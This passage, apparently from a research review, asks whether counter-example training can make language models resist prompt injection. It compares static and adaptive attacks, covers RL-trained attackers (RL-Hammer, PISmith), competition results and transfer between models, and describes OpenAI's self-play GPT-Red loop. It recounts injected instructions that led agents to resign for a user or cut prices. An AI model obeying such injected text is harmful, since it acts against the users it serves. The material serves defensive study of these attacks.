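Suppose the shop's developer collects 1,000 injections and sorts them by technique. Fifteen techniques appear many times and five appear once. The estimated chance that the next injection uses a new technique is 5/1,000, or 0.5%.

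This works because each injection in the set can stand in for the next one to arrive. If we remove each of the 1,000 injections in turn, exactly five use a technique that doesn't appear among the other 999. So about five in 1,000 new injections should use a new technique.

This reasoning assumes that the next injection comes from the same source as the first 1,000. Let p(k) be the share of injections of kind k in the developer's source, and q(k) the share among the attacks that the assistant will face. Then:

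- the estimate approximates the sum of p(k) over the kinds missing from the sample
- the developer needs the sum of q(k) over the same kinds

The two sums are equal if attackers choose techniques in the same proportions as the developer's source. But an attacker who finds that familiar techniques fail will try others. If the attacker uses only techniques missing from the sample, the second sum is 100%, whatever the estimate was. Collecting another 10,000 injections from the same source might lower the estimate to 0.02% without affecting this attacker.

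In PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis labelled 2,000 templates from Agent Security Bench, a common benchmark. All of them manipulated the instruction itself, and 40% also disguised its source. Other classes were absent or almost absent, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance of seeing a new class would be about zero. Damianakis and Psounis also labelled 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people tried to get past the defences of a simulated email assistant. Of these, 69% made the instruction harder to read and 67% gave the assistant a reason to comply. Neither class appeared in the benchmark.

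Most of the competition's entries failed, and some of the disguises were probably meant to fool filters rather than the model. The figures therefore reflect what attackers try against a defence rather than what works, but that is enough to make the estimate misleading.

A low estimate may also mean only that the generator has stopped producing new techniques. A generator that keeps rewording the same three techniques will rarely produce any technique just once, so N₁, and therefore the estimate, will be close to zero.

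### Older results from image classifiers

Researchers met a similar problem earlier with image classifiers, which an attacker can cause to mislabel an image by making small changes to it. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved that resisting such attacks can take far more training data than classifying unaltered images accurately.

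A simple version of their model has two classes of image with 10,000 pixels each. In the first class, every pixel has a true value of either +1 or −1, and in the second class, every pixel has the opposite value. Every pixel also has random noise with a standard deviation of 3. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.5.

Suppose the classifier has only one training image, from the first class. It multiplies each pixel of a new image by the matching pixel of the training image, adds up the results and chooses the first class if the total is positive. For a new image from the first class, the total is about 10,000, give or take 1,000, so the classifier is almost always right. But an attacker can lower the total by about 12,600, which is half the sum of the training image's absolute pixel values. This usually makes the total negative, so the attack usually succeeds.

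Now suppose the classifier averages four training images. This halves the noise, so the attacker can lower the total by only about 7,300, and the classifier almost always withstands the attack. One image was enough for ordinary accuracy, but not for robustness. Schmidt and colleagues let the noise grow in proportion to the fourth root of the number of pixels, d. Ordinary accuracy can still require only one image, but robustness requires a number of training images that grows roughly as √d, whatever the learning method.

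The proof depends on the kind of data. In a second model, where each pixel is either black or white, the classifier can undo the attack by rounding each pixel to the nearer colour, so it needs no extra data.

In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that attacks on adversarially trained classifiers succeeded more often on test images that were farther from the training images. When they altered the contrast and brightness of handwritten digits, the classifiers still recognised the digits but were much more vulnerable to small further changes. Zhang and colleagues used the term "blind spots" for regions that contain valid images but few training images.

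Both results suggest that a language model that performs well on ordinary inputs may still fail on inputs an attacker has chosen, and that a model that resists attacks similar to its training examples may not resist others. PIPETTE's results fit this pattern. AgentDojo's static attacks had an average success rate of 0.5% against the SecOPD model, but one adaptive search succeeded on 30% of the 40 hard cases.

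The mathematics does not carry over so easily. Schmidt and colleagues' attacker can change each pixel only slightly, whereas a prompt injection can be any text that fits in the untrusted slot. This probably makes the language problem harder, since even the type of attack can change after training. On the other hand, their classifier starts with no knowledge, while a language model has learned a great deal from ordinary text before it is trained on any counter-examples. Nobody has proved a similar lower bound on the number of counter-examples a language model needs.

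Defining a blind spot also requires a way to measure how different two attacks are. Shared wording is a poor guide, because two injections can use the same technique with almost no words in common, or different techniques with mostly the same words. Damianakis and Psounis conjecture that working injections form dense regions, one for each technique, with gaps between them. When they grouped templates automatically by how the text was built, the groups matched their labels only moderately well. Without a better measure, a developer can't reliably tell which attacks are far from the training set.

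### The comparison with grammar and arithmetic

Finite data can teach skills with no obvious limit. Children hear a finite number of sentences and learn to form new ones, and a model can learn to add numbers that were not in its training data. If low coverage doesn't stop a model from learning addition, why should it stop one from learning to ignore injections?

This objection is right that a finite set doesn't have to leave gaps. Addition follows a short rule, and a calculator that applies the rule can add numbers it has never added before. If training taught a model the instruction hierarchy equally well, the model wouldn't need an example of every technique. Training does generalise somewhat. After PIPETTE's training, static attacks succeeded on average less than 1% of the time against Qwen3-4B and Llama on two benchmarks that neither model had trained on. But as the tests of surface cues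 showed, a model can do well on new attacks without learning the hierarchy.

People also judge these skills differently. A model that makes a grammatical mistake in one sentence out of 10,000 is fluent, because nobody goes looking for that sentence. A model that adds correctly 99.99% of the time is good at addition, but an opponent who knew which sums it got wrong could make it fail every time. Resistance to prompt injection has to hold up against opponents who choose inputs in this way.

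Arithmetic is also easier because the question contains everything needed to answer it. The sum of 7 and 5 is always 12, but an agent that receives the refund email described earlier can't tell from the text alone whether to pay.

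## Attackers who adapt to the trained model

A gap in a training set does no harm until an attacker finds it. Suppose a dishonest seller posts a kettle review containing an injected instruction, asks the shop's assistant about the kettle and gets an honest summary. The seller can edit the review and ask again. In an *adaptive attack* like this, the attacker revises the attack based on how the defended model behaves. In a static test, the tester runs a fixed list of attacks written without access to the defended model.

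How far an attacker can adapt depends partly on access to the model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels:

- outputs only: the attacker can send any text and read the response, as the seller does
- probabilities: the attacker also learns how probable the model considered each token, which can reveal that a failed attack nearly worked
- weights: the attacker can calculate which changes to the text would help, as GCG does

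The attacker's budget, meaning the number of queries and the amount of computing power, also matters. Nasr and colleagues assume a large budget and an attacker who knows how the defence works, which are both standard assumptions in security research. They wanted to find out whether a defence could be broken at all, and did not try to measure how hard it was to break.

### Why a static test overstates security

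Suppose the shop's developer has a test list of 100 injections. Ninety claim that the customer's request is already finished, and ten pose as the shop's manager. Before training, both kinds work 60% of the time, so the static success rate is 60%. The developer then trains the assistant on examples of the first kind only. Its success rate falls to 2%, while the second kind still works 60% of the time. The static rate is now

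0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 60% = 7.8%

On this test, training seems to have stopped almost nine in ten of the attacks that used to work. But a seller who notices that posing as the manager works better will do only that, and will succeed 60% of the time, exactly as before. If w(k) is the share of the list that uses technique k, and s(k) is that technique's success rate, then:

- static success rate = the sum of w(k) × s(k) over all techniques
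- success rate of an attacker who has found the best technique = the largest s(k)

Training on the most common techniques lowers the sum but can leave the largest s(k) unchanged. The problem is worst when the developer takes the training examples and the test list from the same source, because the model has then been trained on the techniques with the most weight in the test.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* tested a range of defences on Qwen3-4B, comparing the most successful static attack against each defence with the most successful adaptive one. On average, the static attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time and the adaptive attacks 41.8%. The gap was smaller on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at 11.5 percentage points. The defences that did best against static attacks, including Meta-SecAlign, let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks.

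When adaptive attacks succeed more often than static ones, part of the difference comes from extra attempts. Adaptive studies often count a test case as broken if any of many attempts works, whereas a static attack may get only one try.

### Twelve defences and four ways to search

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They used four kinds of search:

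- a gradient method, which needs the weights
- an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning
- an evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts
- a competition with over 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes

Most of the 12 defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, and more than 95% of the time against two that only reword the prompt. Each defence was tested with the attack method expected to work best against it, so these figures can't be used to rank the defences.

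Three of the defences rely on training. One of them, Circuit Breakers, targets jailbreaks, and the trained attacker beat it in 100% of test cases. The same kind of attacker beat StruQ in every case the researchers tried. That attacker had generous access, since its score depended on the target phrase's probability and it could use the StruQ paper's method section. It also placed its text before the data, whereas StruQ's training examples have the injection after the data, so the position shortcut described earlier may explain part of the result. Most of its attempts against the trained defences imitated system-level instructions, which fits the account of role confusion.

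An automatic score can mislead the attacker as well as the developer. Against StruQ, the attacking model got high scores by repeating a phrase many times, which made the target more likely to echo it. These scores showed little about the defence, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

The attack on Meta-SecAlign was the evolutionary search, which needed only the model's outputs and could send up to 800 queries for each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each attack succeeded on models with no extra defence around them, and the median number of queries before the first success. The median leaves out scenarios in which the search never succeeded.

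| Model | Static attack | Search | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

Meta-SecAlign 70B is Llama-3.3 70B with counter-example training, so the first two rows are nearly a before-and-after comparison. Training cut the static success rate by six-sevenths, but it lowered the search's success rate by only four percentage points, and the attacker needed about 23 more queries. Nasr and colleagues conclude that Meta-SecAlign gives essentially no protection against an adaptive attacker. That is fair for agents, though its training did not include tool calls, so AgentDojo was very different from its training examples.

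GPT-5 Mini did better, resisting the search in a quarter of the scenarios. This may be partly because OpenAI trains its models on the instruction hierarchy. Nasr and colleagues believe that a bigger budget would break it as well, but they did not test this. They add that most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so the attacker would need many fresh starts rather than longer runs.

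People still found attacks that the search missed. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, the participants together broke all 29 and the search broke 69%. But this compares hundreds of people with a single run of a program. Only three participants attempted every scenario. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

Nasr and colleagues conclude, as researchers had already learned with image classifiers, that training on a fixed set of attacks fails once the attacker adapts. They argue that only training that searches for new attacks as it goes has given real robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for. If they are right, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign fail because they train on a fixed set, and better training could still work.

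### Gemini's adversarial fine-tuning

For Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind used automated attackers that wrote injections, tested them on Gemini and revised them according to its responses (*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, 2025). The injections tried to make the model send a user's private information to the attacker. Google DeepMind then fine-tuned the model on scenarios with injections of this kind, where the correct response was to carry on with the user's request.

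Adaptive attacks still got through, and the search by Nasr and colleagues later broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario, with a median of 13 queries. By that measure, it was no harder to attack than Llama-3.3 70B. An automated search for training attacks must therefore be strong and varied enough to find what a later attacker will find, and the one used to train Gemini 2.5 evidently wasn't.

Google DeepMind's more recent tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, mentioned earlier, show that adaptive attacks still work on its newer models. The two sets of tests differ too much to show how much Gemini has improved.

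### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

An evolutionary search must start over for every new target text. RL-Hammer (Wen et al., 2025) and PISmith instead train an attacker that can write injections for tasks it was not trained on.

The main obstacle is that nearly every attempt fails against a strong defence, which leaves the attacker little to learn from. RL-Hammer trains against an undefended model at the same time, so that some attempts succeed. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) argues that this gives the attacker mismatched signals. Its method keeps the attempts varied and gives more weight to the rare successes.

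The PISmith team trained its attacker against Meta-SecAlign-8B on 100 examples from one question-answering dataset. The attacker had access only to the model's outputs. The team then tested it on 13 benchmarks, 12 of them new to the attacker, and ran the rival attacks itself. The table gives averages over the 13 benchmarks.

| Attack on Meta-SecAlign-8B | Success per attempt | At least one success in ten attempts |
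|---|---|---|
| Best static attack | 7% | not reported |
| Best search attack | 21% | not reported |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 5% | 13% |
| RL-Hammer | 48% | 70% |
| PISmith | 87% | 100% |

A developer who had tested only the static attacks would have considered the model well protected. PISmith's lowest success rate on any benchmark was 61% per attempt, on questions about long documents where the user had told the model to output only the answer. RL-Hammer's rate there was 1%. Yin and colleagues invented PISmith, so they may have tuned it more carefully than RL-Hammer. On InjecAgent, a simpler benchmark for agents, the two were almost equal, at 99% and 98% per attempt.

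PISmith also worked on commercial models that have been trained to resist injection. On InjecAgent, it succeeded in 95% of attempts against GPT-5-nano, where the static attacks never worked. AgentDojo is harder because an attack counts only if the agent calls the right tool with the right details. The best static attack on GPT-5-nano there succeeded in 2% of test cases, and PISmith succeeded in 24% of attempts. When Yin and colleagues added more varied tasks to the attacker's training, its rate rose to 52%. Varied training therefore helps attackers as well as defenders, and a low success rate may only mean that the attacker's training was too narrow.

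Some trained models resist trained attackers much better. As described earlier, PISmith rarely beat the SecOPD version of Qwen3.6-27B, and OpenAI's attacker rarely beat GPT-5-Mini-R at first.

But a failed attack is hard to interpret. In *RAISED*, PISmith received no reward against most combinations of model and defence, so it had nothing to learn from in those runs. The paper warns that such a run is not evidence of robustness and limits its own claims to static attacks. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an RL-Hammer attack that worked on an undefended Llama-3.1-8B but failed on the fine-tuned version. This is encouraging, but it is a single test case, and another attacker might have succeeded.

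### Whether real attackers can do the same

The third premise in the argument against relying on training was that an attacker chooses an attack after training is done and can search for one that works. Researchers clearly can do this, but defenders object that real attackers have fewer queries, less feedback and less access, and that a provider could detect and block them.

Adaptive attacks sometimes use a very large number of attempts. *Heads of Security* (2026), which tests a different defence, trained its RL-Hammer attackers for 1,240 steps of 80 attempts each, or 99,200 attempts in all. A provider would have a good chance of noticing one customer who sent that many injections. Google DeepMind's evaluation of Gemini assumed that nobody limited or monitored the attacker's queries. *RAISED* treats the ability to query a defended model repeatedly as an additional power, and resistance to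 it as a separate question from the one it studies.

Some evidence also suggests that weaker attackers succeed less often. *Learning to Inject* (2026) presents AutoInject, another attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which assumes a smaller query budget than RL-Hammer and much less access to the target's environment and tasks. It succeeded 21.88% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, far below the 96% that Nasr and colleagues reached with their search. The comparison is rough because the two set-ups also differ in other ways. Still, 21.88% is a serious failure rate for a model on which ready-made templates did not work at all.

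The objection about queries is much weaker when an attack needs only a few. Half of the successful searches against Meta-SecAlign 70B took 37 queries or fewer, which an ordinary customer could send in an afternoon. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from models running with their default safety settings. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked every secret within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but also leaked them all.

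The objection that attackers lack feedback is stronger for indirect injection, because someone who emails a stranger's assistant usually can't read its response, and sending 37 strange emails to one inbox might attract attention. But the attacker can open an account with the same product, test the emails there, and contact the stranger only when one of them works. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes an attacker trained on the defended model as a more realistic threat than a static benchmark. That seems right for a product that anyone can sign up to, but it is less convincing for a private system whose prompts and tools outsiders have never used.

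### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that put human attackers between these extremes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. They could not see the models' weights or probabilities, and the organisers disguised the models' names. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful, such as marking an urgent email as read. In nearly every scenario, the agent's final response also had to show no sign of the harmful action.

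The attackers' success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37. The success rate depended more on a model's family, and so probably on how its company trains its models, than on the model's capability. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on hard science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time on Kimi K2.

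One of the targets was Meta's SecAlign-70B. Its failures came faster at some point between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had by then found strategies they could reuse. A static test couldn't have shown this, because it gives attackers no chance to learn from earlier attempts.

The attackers could read the whole conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, whereas a real attacker would have to guess or find out. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are in a single turn. The rates aren't quite an upper bound on harm, because they omit attacks that worked but left visible signs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its official rate. Most of the models also ran with their reasoning switched off,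 which may have made them easier to fool.

### Transfer between models

If attacks transfer from one model to another, an attacker can practise where nobody is watching. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks from the competition and ran them again on all 13 models and two others. The results depended heavily on which model each attack had originally beaten:

- The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models.
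- Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the more vulnerable models they worked 25% to 64% of the time.

So attacks transfer well from strong models to weak ones, but badly from weak models to strong ones. Forty-four is a small number, and participants who had beaten one model could adapt the same attack for others during the competition, which may make transfer look easier than it is. But the difference between the two directions is too large for this to explain much of it.

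Some attacks needed hardly any adaptation. A group of 63 nearly identical texts by one participant covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. Dziemian and colleagues think such attacks exploit something common to how companies train models to follow instructions. If so, counter-example training at one company would leave much the same gaps as training at another.

The transfer test also included Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. The attacks worked on it 16% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google has probably made the newer model more robust, but the comparison overstates the improvement because the set included attacks that participants had developed specifically against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had no chance to adapt to Gemini 3 Pro, so for that model this was a static test.

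### Open weights and the price of an attack

Anyone can download a model with open weights, such as Meta-SecAlign, and attack it in private, with no limit on queries and no provider to block the account. An application built on Meta-SecAlign therefore has to withstand attackers who may have trained PISmith on an identical copy for as long as they liked. Blocking people who send too many queries doesn't stop these attackers, because they may need only one attempt by the time they plant an injection in a real document. On average, 87% of PISmith's single attempts worked.

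The attacks on Qwen transferred poorly to Claude, which suggests that open weights are less of a threat to the most robust closed models. An attacker would probably have to practise on the target model itself or on one about as strong, where the provider can at least watch for such attempts.

Computing power is rarely a serious obstacle. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. Human effort can also be cheap. The competition had a prize fund of $40,000 and produced 8,648 successful attacks, or less than $5 per attack, although this ignores participants' unpaid time.

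Planting an indirect injection takes even less effort. The dishonest seller needs to post only one review, and every assistant that looks up the kettle for a customer will read it. The seller doesn't have to know who those customers are, or do any extra work when the attack fails on one of them.

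## Generating new counter-examples throughout training

The first premise in the argument against relying on training was that the training set is finite. Supporters of training can accept this and reply that the set can change. A developer can search for attacks that work on the current model, train on them, and search again. For example, the shop's developer could run a program that writes new kettle reviews every day. Any review that got the assistant to recommend the rival shop would become a counter-example for training the next version.

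### The Atlas loop

OpenAI uses a loop like this for ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI first trained a language model by reinforcement learning to attack the agent. Before submitting an attack, this model can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The model can then revise the draft and test it again, as many times as its budget allows.

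Customers don't get the agent's full reasoning, so outside attackers learn less from a failed attempt. OpenAI hopes that its access to this reasoning, together with its computing power, will let it find attacks before anyone else does.

In one attack the model found, an email contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI says some of the attacker's strategies had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports.

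When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent against it, giving priority to the attacks that currently succeed. It also uses records of these attacks to improve its monitoring and other safeguards, and it can add techniques that real attackers are using. By December 2025, all Atlas users had a model trained this way. OpenAI did not publish success rates for the old and new versions, so it is hard to tell how much the update helped.

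### Training the attacker and defender together

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, came from a tighter loop called *self-play*, in which the attacker and the models it attacks train at the same time. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe the method. (Eric Wallace also led OpenAI's 2024 work on the instruction hierarchy.) Each round has six steps:

1. The training program picks a defender, a task and a place where an outsider could insert text, such as a web page that the defender will read.
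2. It gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to send private data to an outside address.
3. The attacker tests drafts on the defender and submits one.
4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules.
5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models according to their scores.

The rules limit the attacker to what a real outsider might control, usually a single tool result or a few ordinary files. For instance, the attacker can rewrite a page that a search returns, but not the search tool itself. An attack that breaks the rules scores zero. Otherwise, the attacker could learn to win by breaking them, and the defender would train on attacks that no outsider could carry out.

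In a simplified version of the scoring, the kettle review could lead to three results:

| What the assistant does | Attacker's score | Defender's score |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends the rival shop | 1 | 0 |
| Summarises the review | 0 | 1 |
| Refuses to answer | 0 | 0 |

The last row keeps the defender from winning by refusing everything.

OpenAI made most of the training tasks by adapting ones it already used to teach its models ordinary skills, such as browsing, reading email and writing code. As it adds tasks to teach new skills, it can turn those into attack scenarios too.

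To test whether training the attacker helps, Wallace and colleagues trained copies of a small GPT-5 model on tasks from IH-Challenge, each against one of three attackers. The first attacker was a fixed language model that wrote attacks without testing them. The second was a fixed model that could test its drafts, as in the original IH-Challenge training. The third learned through self-play. The copy trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and became the most robust on held-out tests of direct injection.

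During self-play, the attacker's success rate repeatedly rose when it found a new approach and fell when the defender learned to resist it. Early attacks were simple attempts to override the system prompt, while later ones were more complex, such as text that imitates the defender's reasoning. Later versions of the attacker did better against nearly every version of the defender, including old ones, so the attacker had not simply forgotten its earlier attacks.

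OpenAI then trained GPT-Red on a much larger scale, starting from GPT-5.5 and with about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on a recent GPT-5 model. In a copy of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026). Part of that lead comes from being able to test drafts. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack untested, and much better when it could practise on the target.

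GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and attacks it had developed in a simulation worked on the real agent. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

### One defender or many

When Wallace and colleagues first tried self-play with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks because of how it was scored. Suppose assistant A recommends the rival shop 60% of the time when a reviewer poses as the shop's manager, but only 10% of the time when a reviewer claims the customer's request is already finished. An attacker that trains only against A will score best by posing as the manager every time, so it gains nothing by learning the other trick.

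Now suppose the developer adds assistant B, which has the opposite weaknesses, and the training program picks A or B at random. An attacker that always poses as the manager succeeds only 35% of the time, (60% + 10%) / 2. An attacker that first tests which assistant it is facing can choose the better trick and succeed 60% of the time. Training therefore rewards the attacker for learning both tricks and finding out which one to use.

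This only works if the defenders have different weaknesses. If the manager trick fooled both A and B, the attacker could keep using it against both. Wallace and colleagues found it especially useful to include defenders that were very robust to different kinds of attack.

Wallace and colleagues also trained an attacker against nine fixed models and tried each successful attack on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to exploit particular models' weaknesses. But this is only indirect evidence of variety, because an attack can fail on another model due to minor details of its wording. They also read GPT-Red's attacks and judged them to be diverse, but did not measure how many known techniques they covered. Such a measurement matters because, in the experiments with PIPETTE, generators with safeguards against repetition still mostly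 reworded a few techniques.

### What GPT-5.6 resists

OpenAI used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. Wallace and colleagues report these results, all with the models using roughly the same high level of reasoning:

| Test | Source of the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections that imitate the model's reasoning | An attacker that specialised in them | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
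| New attacks on scenarios like those in the 2025 competition | GPT-Red, which could test drafts on GPT-5.6 | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
| The strongest held-out attacks, and held-out datasets and domains | GPT-Red | Resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the set |
| Attacks from the 2025 competition | Humans | Resisted all of them, apart from one case that the grader marked wrongly |

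The same model can resist every attack in one test and only about half in another, mainly because of how OpenAI chose the attacks.

The human attacks date from 2025, before GPT-5.6 existed, so nobody had adapted them to it. The imitations of reasoning also came from a fixed list, and OpenAI knew about this class of attack long before it finished training GPT-5.6. GPT-5.1 had learned to follow the instruction hierarchy, but its training didn't include attacks from a strong trained attacker. The jump from 5.2% to 95.9% therefore shows that training can be very effective against a known class of attack, even one to which earlier training had left a model highly vulnerable.

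The held-out attacks were harder because OpenAI selected them for strength. It measured how often each of GPT-Red's attacks worked on a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. Suppose 990 of 1,000 malicious reviews never fool the shop's assistant, and the other ten each fool it half the time. The attack success rate against the same assistant is 0.5% on all 1,000 reviews but 50% on those ten.

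The held-out sets also included one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and all of agentic coding, in which the model edits files and runs commands. GPT-5.6 had no injection training on coding tasks, so its improvement there is good evidence that what it learned extends to new situations. But GPT-Red wrote these attacks too, so the setting changed more than the attacker did, as in OpenAI's 2024 test of injections in unfamiliar tools.

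The figure of less than 4% is low partly because of how OpenAI counts attempts. In a note that it added in August to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it defines the rate as:

successful attacks / total queries to the defender

Drafts that fail while GPT-Red is still practising therefore lower its success rate. If it sent 20 queries in each of 100 scenarios and succeeded once in each of 75 scenarios, its rate would be only 3.75%. The 84% for GPT-5.1 is a share of scenarios, so the difference between it and a per-query rate doesn't measure progress. On the other hand, the test left out OpenAI's other safeguards, so real attackers would probably succeed less often.

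TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports success rates for indirect injection of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. The rate for direct injection against Sol was 0.05%. Indirect attacks may remain more successful because an agent has to read emails and web pages closely to do its job, whereas a customer's assistant usually has no reason to obey a user who contradicts the system prompt.

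OpenAI also tested whether GPT-5.6 had become less capable or more likely to refuse harmless requests, and says that it had not.

### Progress from one release to the next

OpenAI reports that GPT-Red's success rate has fallen with every new model. Scores on two older tests, which use known attacks, have improved as well. The first puts injections in results from connected services, and the second uses stronger attacks in search results and function outputs. OpenAI gives these scores, where 100% means that no attack worked:

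| Model | Connected services | Search and function outputs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |

It is uncertain how much of this came from self-play. OpenAI used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red to train earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues, or GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. If the announcement is right, the biggest jump in the first column came before OpenAI trained with these attackers. Each release also changed in many other ways.

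The amount of reasoning a model does may also affect its resistance. In August, OpenAI updated the versions of Sol and Luna in ChatGPT and tested them at their lowest reasoning settings. According to *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for that update, they resisted known injections only about as well as OpenAI's earlier fast models. GPT-5.6's resistance at high reasoning may therefore not hold for every version in every product.

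OpenAI continued the training with GPT-Red's approach in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that robustness on the indirect test rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cut the failure rate by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Astra's robustness to direct injection reached 99.99%.

The same card includes a test with Gray Swan, an outside company that specialises in attacking AI systems. The test used 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's competitions in early 2026. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra, averaged over the harmful behaviours tested.

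That is a large improvement, but only about threefold. The two tests count success differently, so their ratios are not strictly comparable, but we would expect this pattern if a model resists the attacker it trained against better than it resists other attackers. The version of Astra that Gray Swan tested also had safeguards switched on, so training may not account for all of the improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score on the 2025 human attacks, but its 27.0% shows that attacks only a few months newer could succeed when they were selected and repeated.

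A newer model is not always more robust than the last one. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October 7 figures for GPT-6 Sol, another model in the family. It matched Astra's 99.99% on direct injection but scored 97.13% on indirect injection. If the test was the same, its failure rate on indirect injection was about a quarter lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's but more than ten times Astra's.

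Other kinds of robustness can also get worse. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's review of the November system card for GPT-6.2, quotes OpenAI as observing "regressions in jailbreak resistance", which led it to adjust how readily the models refuse high-risk requests. Jailbreaks are a different problem from prompt injection, but GPT-Red's training covers both. Robustness that has risen steadily over several releases may therefore still fall in the next one.

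### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning to teach Claude to resist injections. Wallace and colleagues group this method with others that use attacks written by people, written by prompted language models, or taken from real incidents. They argue that such collections are too small to protect a model from an attacker who adapts. Anthropic has disclosed too little about its training data for outsiders to judge whether that applies to Claude.

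Claude's results also vary greatly between settings. SuperAlign, a personal blog, relays figures from Anthropic's tests, apparently of Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded within 200 attempts. When the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with up to 200. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. These figures are second-hand, but they suggest that a loop that finds no more attacks in one setting may still find many in another.

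Google DeepMind also used automated attackers to train Gemini 2.5, but these attackers were evidently not strong or varied enough to prepare it for the search by Nasr and colleagues. With GPT-Red, OpenAI is trying to fix this by using a stronger attacker and more varied targets. Milad Nasr, who led the work that broke Gemini, helped build GPT-Red.

### How well this answers the first premise

The results from GPT-5.6 and Astra are strong evidence that counter-examples can teach a model more than how to recognise a fixed list of attacks. The models improved on unfamiliar datasets, on a domain that OpenAI had excluded from their injection training, and on human-written attacks. A developer with a strong attacker can also keep finding attacks that nobody would have thought to include in the original set.

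Even so, the set of counter-examples is finite whenever a developer releases a model, and the model's weights then stay the same until the next update. The loop gives the developer another chance to fix a weakness, but only after somebody has found it.

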